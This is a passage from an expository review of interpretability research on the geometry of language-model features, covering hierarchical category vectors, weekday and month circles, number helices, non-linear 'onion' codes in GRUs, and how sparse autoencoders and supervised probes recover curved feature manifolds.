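Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), objected that almost any set of concepts would produce these shapes. Their argument starts with an imaginary model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening can make all six token vectors orthogonal. Now invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the dot product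 of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. "Blegg" is therefore orthogonal to "lant" minus "blegg", exactly as in a real hierarchy, although the categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues used the sum of the vectors, for which this particular relation fails, but the average repairs the example.)

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in n dimensions have cosines that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions that is about 0.02, so you would expect near-orthogonality by default. Polytopes are also easy to find, because a random point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

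Golechha and colleagues supported this by running Park and colleagues' code on other data. Categories of unrelated objects formed the same shapes as animal categories, and so did animal categories in an untrained, random unembedding matrix. In their plots, joy and sadness looked orthogonal rather than opposite. They worried that this would prevent steering from one to the other by reversing a vector.

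In a comment under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post on the same experiments, a member of Park's team pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22, well above the random level, so they still did not point in opposite directions. Park's team also argued that the two vectors needn't be opposites, because some contexts make both words more likely.

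The reply also described new controls, which the paper now includes. When the team replaced each category's parent with a random category, the cosines moved far from zero, so high dimension alone can't explain the result. When the team instead shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the right angles remained, as in the "blegg" example, because the child's words were still a subset of the parent's. The team then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

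A rough calculation explains the −0.2. Suppose the word vectors are random and the child category is half the size of its parent. Sampling 70% of each separately doesn't change the expected dot product of the two averages, but it makes the parent's average longer. The expected cosine is then −0.24. This effect does not occur with real word vectors because the words in a category share a component, which each sample recovers.

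The controls answer the objection for WordNet hierarchies, but the polytopes still aren't evidence of meaning, because meaningless categories form them too. The controls also suggest some caution about the Llama 2 results, where random directions would also typically have cosines of about 0.02. The steering results and the overlaps between related concepts are more informative there than the many near-zero cosines.

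### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

Park and colleagues used one fixed inner product throughout. Yao and colleagues suggest asking, for any measurement, which changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. They consider three kinds of change, each a special case of the one above it in this table. Here Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a positive number and t is a constant vector.

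| Change of coordinates | Formula | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | h → Ah + t, with A invertible | Rank, the span of a set of directions, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity | h → cQh + t | Also angles and cosines between directions, leading principal components, nearest neighbours, estimates of intrinsic dimension from distances |
| Isometry | h → Qh + t | Also lengths, distances, the size of a steering step, the reconstruction error of an SAE |

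The map from the cat example turns the weekday circle into an ellipse about 2.6 times as long as it is wide. The days still lie in order around a closed curve in a plane, as they would after any affine map. But only similarities keep them equally spaced on a circle, so that property depends on the inner product.

An analysis with several steps is usually only as robust as its least robust step. Finding a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another works under any affine map. Comparing that vector with others by cosine works only under similarities, and reporting how large a multiple you added works only under isometries. Yao and colleagues note that studies differ in whether they rescale their steering vectors. A strength of 2 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

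### Angles between attention keys

The model's architecture allows some changes of coordinates that don't affect its output. In an attention block, the model multiplies the activation at each position by two learned matrices to get a query and a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a score that determines how much information moves between the two positions. If you multiply all the keys by an invertible matrix and all the queries by its inverse transpose, every score stays the same, and so does the model's output.

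For example, a query (2, 3) gives the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores of 2 and 3. The map from the cat example turns the keys into (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its inverse transpose turns the query into (2, 1). The scores are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the keys has risen from 0 to 0.71. Two models can therefore compute the same function with different angles between their keys.

Many recent models also rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an amount that depends on position. This rotation restricts the allowed changes of coordinates, but you can still rescale each pair separately, which is enough to change the cosines. These coordinate changes take place inside the attention block, so they don't affect the residual stream.

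This has consequences for a method called KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works. They point out that it could discard different keys in two models that compute the same function. They propose measuring the distance between keys k₁ and k₂ by

d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that the model actually produces. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it stays the same under every allowed change of coordinates. The causal inner product follows a similar idea, since it measures a steering vector by its effect on the logits.

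Training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in those weights are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues' framework allows such claims, but they attribute these facts to the weights and the training run rather than to the function the model computes. Anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the same geometry appears across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. Someone building a monitor for a single model may not need to generalise. However, Euclidean angles reflect meaning fairly well in Llama 2 but not in Gemma, so checking only Llama 2 would have led to the wrong conclusion about Gemma.

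## Testing whether one direction is enough

You can always describe a plane as two directions, so finding a concept in a plane doesn't by itself refute the claim that features are one-dimensional. The two directions might be separate features that often occur together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and four colleagues at MIT proposed a way to distinguish such a pair from a single two-dimensional feature, and applied it to the circles of weekdays and months.

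### When a plane holds one feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function f that assigns a vector to every text in which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if you can rotate and shift its coordinates to split them into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. Either a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or the feature is a mixture of two features that never occur together, where b is zero in some of the texts and a and b follow a different distribution in the rest.

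Latitude and longitude are their example of independence, although real places only roughly fit because people aren't spread evenly over the globe. Dog breeds are their example of a mixture. If each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one breed at a time, there's no reason to treat the breeds as one large feature.

Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The separability index is

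S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A high value means that no rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over all vectors v and constants c, and ε is 0.1. In plain words, you look for the thin, straight band that contains the most points, and M is the share of points inside it. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

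For example, suppose the seven days of the week are equally common. If each day has its own direction, at right angles to the others, then Monday's coordinate is zero on six days out of seven and M is 0.86. If the days lie on the ideal circle, the best band contains only two of them and M is 0.29. The mutual information is at least 1.95 bits however the circle is rotated. Engels and colleagues treated values under 0.5 bits as small in their synthetic examples.

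Neither index measures roundness. Seven points scattered at random across a plane would usually look irreducible too, so you still have to look at the shape of any set of points that scores well.

### Searching an autoencoder's dictionary

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues turned to SAEs. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but an SAE would then need both of them for almost every point, and its training penalises using many vectors at once. They argued that it will instead learn many vectors spread around the circle and use only a few at a time. Neighbouring vectors then have a high cosine similarity, which suggests a search in three steps:

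1. Group the dictionary vectors into clusters by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the vectors in one cluster, and skip any activation that uses none of them.
3. Project the results onto planes and compute both indices.

The planes come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

Researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye and found three circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. They then ranked all the clusters by S(1 − M), which combines two indices, S and M. The days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. A different formula combining the indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices are therefore useful for narrowing a search, but the researchers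 had already found the circles by eye, and the months' rank depends heavily on the formula.

The same search in Mistral 7B started from 65,536 dictionary vectors and gave about 2,700 clusters. The researchers inspected about 2,000 of these and again found circles for days and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. On these circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

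The GPT-2 circles also had a third dimension, which tracked intensity and changed the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Chris Olah's definition of linearity predicts this shape, but the cone is weak evidence of linearity because an SAE adds non-negative multiples of fixed vectors, and such sums always form a cone.

### Moving Monday to Thursday

A model may have a circle in its activations without using it. To test for this, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle.

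| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers used patching, which means replacing an activation, or part of one, with a value that belongs to a different prompt. They first fitted a circular probe. It takes the five leading principal components of the activation at the weekday's token and maps them linearly to

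(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Then they replaced the prompt's point with another day's exact place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. After this, only two numbers tell the model which day the prompt names. If the model now answers as though the prompt had said Thursday instead of Monday, those two numbers are sufficient for the task.

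They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months, and compared the logits of the old and new answers. In the early layers, patching the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing just the five leading components. This last comparison somewhat overstates the circle's advantage, because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, and some of it may still have encoded the old day.

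A probe fitted to the task might find a plane that suits only that task. To check this, the researchers patched Mistral using the plane from its SAE cluster, which they had found without any arithmetic prompts. At layer 8, this left the old answer's logit 2.01 below the new one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When they reused both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE probe still produced a gap of 2.32, while the fitted probe had no effect. I find this hard to explain unless the plane is a real part of how the model stores weekdays.

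The baselines leave out the most direct comparison, a patch along a single direction. The seven points can be projected onto a slightly tilted line so that each lands at a different position, so one number could in principle identify the day. An appendix to the paper considers a definition based on intervention, under which a feature's dimension is that of the smallest subspace you can swap between prompts to get the other prompt's answer. The researchers chose not to use it because it needs a chosen set of prompts, while the statistical definition allows a search without one.

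Their next experiment comes closer to testing the shape. In layer 5 of Mistral, they set the activation to points across the plane, from the circle's centre out to twice its radius, and recorded the model's top answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. The points covered the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, which should act like a faint mixture of Tuesday and Wednesday under Olah's definition. Top answers can't show whether the effect is fainter there, but they support the idea that points at the same angle represent the same day at different distances from the centre.

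### Very early on Monday

If the circle represents continuous time, different times on the same day should fall at different points on it. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations from layer 30. The activations for early times lay closer to the previous day, and those for late times lay closer to the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubted that they mean much. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

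They then had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along an early–late direction outside the weekday plane changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. The predicted time of day therefore depends on a single direction and hardly at all on the circle.

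Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate weekday states that happen to lie in a ring, and their later steering experiments also support this view. This doesn't make the one-dimensional account correct, since seven separate points can still need a plane, but it does undermine the stronger claim that the arcs between the points represent something.

They also tested sentences that are split between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became more evenly balanced, the activation at the end of the sentence moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27% of the radius at an even split, but stayed close to one day's ray. This fits Olah's idea that a weaker feature has a shorter vector. It fits his condition that features combine by addition less well, because adding a weak Monday vector to a weak Tuesday vector should give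 a point between the two days. Perhaps the model represents only one of the days at that position, in which case the sentences don't test addition.

A second replication, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), limits what the patching results show. It also found circles at the day and month tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, but the model doesn't seem to get its answer by rotating them. For six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the internal result of "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The sum appears by layer 18, but a circle for the answer can't be read reliably until layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues had called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but in this model they seem more like a way of representing the input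 month.

### Superposition with planes

If some features need several dimensions, the usual account of superposition has to change. Engels and colleagues proposed the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, which writes an activation as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is now an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace. The rest of the account stays the same, except that the subspaces must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that unit vectors from two different subspaces have a dot product of at most δ.

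They proved that the number of such features can still grow exponentially with the model's dimension d. The number they could guarantee grows roughly as

exp(C d δ² / k²)

where C is a constant and k is the largest number of dimensions that any feature has. Going from lines to planes therefore divides the exponent by four. Their upper limit is much higher, so the real cost could be smaller, but a model may have good reason to keep its features as low-dimensional as it can.

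There is little evidence for the hypothesis, as its proposers acknowledge. They don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many such features.

Their definitions are also purely statistical, so whether a feature counts as irreducible depends on the text. In a collection that mentioned only Mondays and Thursdays, the weekday circle would shrink to two points on a line, even though the model was the same. A feature can also meet the definition of irreducible without the model using it.

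### Numbers on a helix

Numbers look like an easy case for a single direction, since they come in order. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did find a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in order in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They also found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They combined these in what they call a generalised helix:

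helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list has nine entries, and the matrix C gives each one a direction in activation space. For the number 27, the first entry is 27. The number is seven tenths of the way round the circle with period 10, at the same point as 7 and 17. Its position on the circle with period 2 shows that it is odd.

To test the fit, they ran the model on one sum, replaced the activation of its first number with the point on the helix for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation for the different number, its first nine principal components, the circles without the straight line, and a polynomial curve. The table gives each method's best result over all layers of GPT-J, as a percentage of the best result for the real activation. A value above 100% means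 the substitute raised the logit more than the real activation did.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation, and clearly more than the nine principal components do. The circles alone, without the line, recover nearly as much as the full helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may use other structure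 for those tasks. They also found helical representations in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found periodic patterns in much newer models, with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS and Kimi-Linear. They warn against overinterpreting these peaks, because such peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

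A peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that the last digit can be recovered. Suppose a model stores each number below 100 as the sum of its digits. The average for numbers ending in 3 is higher than for those ending in 2, which produces a pattern with period 10. But 3, 12, 21 and 30 all have the same value, so you can't recover the last digit. Fu and colleagues saw something similar in an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. It had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet linear probes for the last digit did no better than chance. Probes on the transformer scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on trained language models with up to 671 billion parameters came close to perfect.

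A single direction can't represent the whole helix, but each of its coordinates has its own direction. Olah's first condition for linearity, addition, also seems to hold. At the end of a prompt like "27+14=", Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the activation well as helix(27) + helix(14) + helix(41). Nobody has checked whether a fainter mention of a number gives a shorter vector, so Olah's second condition remains open.

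It is also unclear whether the helix is one feature. Among the numbers from 0 to 99, being odd or even is independent of the remainder after division by 5. The parts of the helix that represent these two properties would, by themselves, be separable under the definition of Engels and colleagues. But neither part is independent of the rest of the helix, because the straight-line component alone determines the number.

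### Position stored as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found an encoding that violates linearity more seriously. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that read one token at a time and update a single vector as they go, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The final vector therefore has to store every token and its position.

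The smallest networks gave each token one direction and used the vector's length to mark the position. In a simplified version with two tokens, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then stored as

(1, 0) + 0.1 (0, 1) + 0.01 (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To read the sequence back, the network outputs the token stored at the largest magnitude, subtracts it, and moves on to the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

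No linear probe can read the second token from this code. The second token is A when the first coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11, and B when it is 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01. No threshold separates the A values from the B values, and the second coordinate adds no information because the two coordinates always sum to 1.11.

The researchers tested this by trying to edit tokens inside the trained networks. They searched for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring positions, and swapped the contents of these subspaces between sequences. For the onion code, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by the position's scale. The table gives the share of edits that produced the right sequence.

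| Size of running vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit works at every size, including in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network lacks them. The failure of both linear methods in the two smallest networks is stronger evidence, because those networks still repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly. A faulty search doesn't seem to explain this failure, since the same search found subspaces in equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input.

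Limited space is a plausible reason for the difference. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions, while the onion code needs only 30.

The onion code satisfies the addition part of Olah's definition of linearity, because the running vector is a sum of token vectors, but it fails the scaling part. Making A's vector ten times longer changes "A in second place" into "A in first place" instead of representing "A in second place" more strongly. Lee and colleagues list the circles, the helix and the onion code together as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, but only the onion code is a counterexample to linearity itself.

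We don't know whether language models contain such codes. Csordás and colleagues studied only small GRUs on a task that lets the network read out its memory in a fixed order, and an onion code does not work for looking up the fifth token directly. They suspect that large models could still develop something similar, since those models also have to fit many features into a limited space.

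## Finding a curved feature and checking that it is one

Researchers who studied weekdays and numbers knew which values to compare. When a feature hasn't been identified in advance, researchers usually start with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels. But an SAE represents every activation as a sum of fixed directions, so it can't represent a curve as a single object.

### How an SAE covers a circle

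Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Four dictionary vectors are enough to reconstruct every point, with one pointing each way along the plane's two axes. Both directions are needed because an SAE's activations can't be negative. SAEs with 8 or 24 vectors still reached a slightly lower loss. Their vectors spread around the circle, as Engels and colleagues had argued they would, and each was active only on its own arc, a pattern researchers call tiling.

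Training penalises the total strength of the vectors an SAE uses, so adding vectors around a circle keeps lowering the loss, but by less each time. For a rough calculation, suppose the SAE rebuilds each point on the circle exactly from the two nearest of several evenly spaced vectors. With four vectors, a point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. With 24 vectors, that total is only 1.01. The average total over the whole circle falls from 1.27 with four vectors to 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

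The worry is that an SAE might spend its vectors on tiling common manifolds and miss rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budget problem. The SAE has N vectors and gives nᵢ of them to feature i, which is active in a fraction pᵢ of the activations. If L(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it is active, training minimises

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

This assumes that each vector serves only one feature and that the features lie in orthogonal subspaces. If every feature is a single direction, a second vector for the same feature gains nothing, so the SAE learns the N most common features. For manifolds, a second or a hundredth vector may still help. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on each feature is proportional to n^(−β). At the best allocation, one more vector lowers the total loss equally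 wherever it goes, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If α is smaller than β, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many vectors finds about five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where α was 0.5, β was much smaller, and only the most common feature was a manifold. The SAE had 100 million vectors but found only 3 million features.

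Nobody knows the real values of α and β. Michaud and colleagues measured β for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions and got about 0.05, which is low enough to cause concern. They estimated α from how quickly the activity of dictionary vectors falls with rank in SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The slopes were between −0.57 and −0.74, and they took α to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case.

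Their best evidence against the worry comes from another toy experiment, in which the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature's intensity varied. The loss then levelled off at about two vectors per dimension, which is just enough for a set of ordinary coordinates. This is probably because the arc a vector responds to now depends on the radius. A vector that becomes active when the projection onto it exceeds 0.9 responds to points within 26 degrees at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and to nothing at radius 0.5. Since the weekday circles in GPT-2 also vary in radius, real SAEs may waste fewer vectors than the earlier simulation suggests.

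Michaud and colleagues also checked real SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Tightly packed tiles should have neighbours with a cosine close to 1, but few vectors had such a neighbour. In one SAE, they examined the vectors whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97, and in each case that neighbour was never active. They left open whether feature manifolds crowd out rare features in practice.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

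An SAE might do better than tiling. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds and define what it would mean for an SAE to capture one of them. Suppose the manifold lies in a subspace of k dimensions. The SAE captures it if some fixed group S of at most k dictionary vectors rebuilds every point x on the manifold to within a tolerance ε:

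‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the vectors dᵢ in S

Here zᵢ is the strength that the SAE gives to dᵢ. They proved that capture follows under three conditions:

- Some k dictionary vectors span the manifold's subspace.
- No two dictionary vectors have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value, where μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE rebuilds the manifold's points with a small error.

For the weekday circle, k is 2 and the cosines must stay below 1/3. A dictionary that tiles the circle with 24 vectors breaks this condition, since neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.97. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks vectors one at a time and may give them negative strengths. With non-negative strengths, two vectors can represent only the points in a wedge of the plane, so they can't cover a circle around the origin. The theorem therefore shows what is possible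 with a good dictionary, but it doesn't establish what training produces.

Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can fall short of capturing a manifold. In shattering, each vector covers its own patch of the manifold and rarely overlaps with the others, as if the SAE had one vector for Monday and another for Tuesday. In dilution, many vectors overlap, so several respond to Monday and some of those also respond to Sunday or Tuesday. Both can give a low reconstruction error, so the error alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

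To see when each occurs, they built data from known shapes. They took eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, made six versions of each, and placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of four points, each from a different manifold. They then trained SAEs with 512 dictionary vectors and a fixed limit, from 3 to 25, on how many could be active at once. Capture was best at a limit of about 4. The manifolds shattered at lower limits and became diluted at high ones.

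The real test used SAEs of five designs, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 vectors, and covered nine concepts such as colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. As the most useful dictionary vectors for each concept were added one by one, the share of variance they jointly explained kept rising well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies before it levelled off, which indicates dilution. For years, most of the SAEs had some vectors that responded to years spaced ten apart and others that tracked the decade. The individual vectors differed between SAEs, but their combined responses along a given manifold were very similar.

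This is convincing evidence that you can miss a structure by reading dictionary vectors one at a time, but weaker evidence that curved features are everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues list five of their nine concepts, including temperature and age, as lines or one-dimensional continua. You'd need evidence that these bend before concluding that one direction isn't enough to represent them.

### Grouping dictionary vectors by when they are active

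If an SAE spreads a manifold over many dictionary vectors, you have to work out which ones belong together. Similar directions are an unreliable guide, because under capture the vectors that span a manifold may be nearly orthogonal. If a dictionary has one vector per weekday, Monday's and Thursday's have a cosine of −0.90. Clustering by direction did find the weekday circle, probably because neighbouring vectors were close enough to form a chain, but neighbours won't always be that close.

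Bhalla and colleagues instead use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It describes which vectors are active together:

1. For many activations, record whether each dictionary vector i is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1).
2. Fit the probability of each pattern s as p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where the first sum runs over pairs.
3. Group the vectors that have strong couplings Jᵢⱼ, whether positive or negative.
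4. Keep a group if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its strengths.

hᵢ accounts for how often vector i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between vectors i and j once the others are taken into account. The couplings Jᵢⱼ are mostly positive under capture, because the whole group is active together, and mostly negative under shattering, because when one vector is active the others are not. Dilution produces a mix of positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups harder to find.

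Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with other measures on colours, weekdays and temperature, using labels to pick the three best dictionary vectors for each concept. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one vector is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test used only nine vectors, so it shows that cosine similarity can fail but not how often.

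The method recovered temperature, colours and political bias when run without labels on one SAE. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still describe grouping after the fact as a workaround, because it depends on how cleanly the SAE tiled the manifold.

### Comparing candidate shapes

If you can label the values of a concept, you can skip the SAE. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, test shapes chosen in advance. Their method, SMDS, works as follows:

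1. Collect activations xᵢ with numerical labels yᵢ, such as the day of the year on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a shape, which determines an ideal distance dᵢⱼ between every two labels.
3. Find the linear map W into three dimensions that minimises Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)².
4. On activations held back from the fit, compute the stress S = Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².
5. Repeat for the other shapes and compare the stress.

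For a circle, the ideal distance is the chord length, so it is 2 for dates half a year apart and about 0.52 for dates a month apart. For clusters, the ideal distance is 0 if two labels are equal and 1 otherwise. The remaining shapes are a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, and a variant of the circle.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts in which three people each do something at a stated time, followed by a question about one of them. They tested several models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the best-scoring shapes for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, along with their scores, −log S, where higher is better.

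| What the question asks | Winning shape | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it first, given dates | Circle | 2.50 |
| Who did it in a given season | Clusters | 7.03 |
| Whose workshop ends first | Logarithmic line | 3.12 |
| Who is oldest, given historical events | Semicircle | 2.19 |
| Who does it most often | Logarithmic line | 3.73 |
| Who did it last, given times of day | Circle | 1.28 |

The first two rows use the same kind of sentence. At the date, the activations lie on a circle, but by the end of a question about seasons they form clusters. "The model represents dates on a circle" is therefore incomplete unless you state the token position and the question.

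Fitting a line to durations gave a score of 2.2 to 2.6 with the real labels and about 0.5 with random ones, so the method doesn't find a shape in just any data. But the leading shapes often scored so close together that Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to choose between them. For dates, the runner-up in two of their three main models was a semicircle, which puts 1 January and 31 December as far apart as possible, while a circle puts them side by side. They suggest that a model may hold several valid representations at once, which is plausible because one set of activations can support several linear maps. The number helix, for instance, contains both a line and a circle.

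SMDS also can't discover a shape that nobody proposed. For cities around the world, a sphere scored 2.29 in Llama, ahead of a flat map at 1.93. This shows that a linear map recovers three ordinary coordinates whose straight-line distances resemble those on a globe. Although a sphere is intrinsically curved, the result doesn't make the case for differential geometry, because it doesn't show that the model uses distances along the surface.

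To check whether the model uses these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added noise at the date token in the first layer. Noise in the two dimensions found by SMDS lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the plane. But noise in the plane would lower accuracy however the points were arranged in it, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses their circular arrangement.

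### Learning the curve from the labels

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which finds a curve without researchers having to propose its shape. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed quantity, such as the year. The Manifold Probe learns which functions of the year a linear probe can predict, and builds the curve from them. Earlier work on how models count characters had instead fitted separate probes to different ranges of the character count.

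It assumes that an activation x is the sum φ(z) + η, where z is the concept's value, φ(z) is the point on the curve, and η is everything else in the text. It also assumes that η is independent of z. The method has two stages:

1. Find the function f, probe vector w and constant b that minimise Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)², plus penalties for a large w and a wiggly f. Require f to have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would win. Then repeat for further functions, each uncorrelated with those before it.
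2. For each function fₖ, use linear regression to find the direction uₖ along which the activations change as fₖ(z) changes.

The estimated curve is then

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

For the ideal circle, the two functions would be the cosine and sine of the angle. Modell builds each f from cubic splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short pieces. With the penalties fixed, the first stage can be solved exactly, without trial and error. The two stages also separate reading from writing, because w is a probe vector and u is a representation vector.

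This directly tests whether the curve bends. If f₁ is the only function the probe can predict on held-out data, every point φ(z) lies along u₁ and one direction is enough, even if the points are unevenly spaced. Each additional function the probe can predict is evidence that the curve leaves that line.

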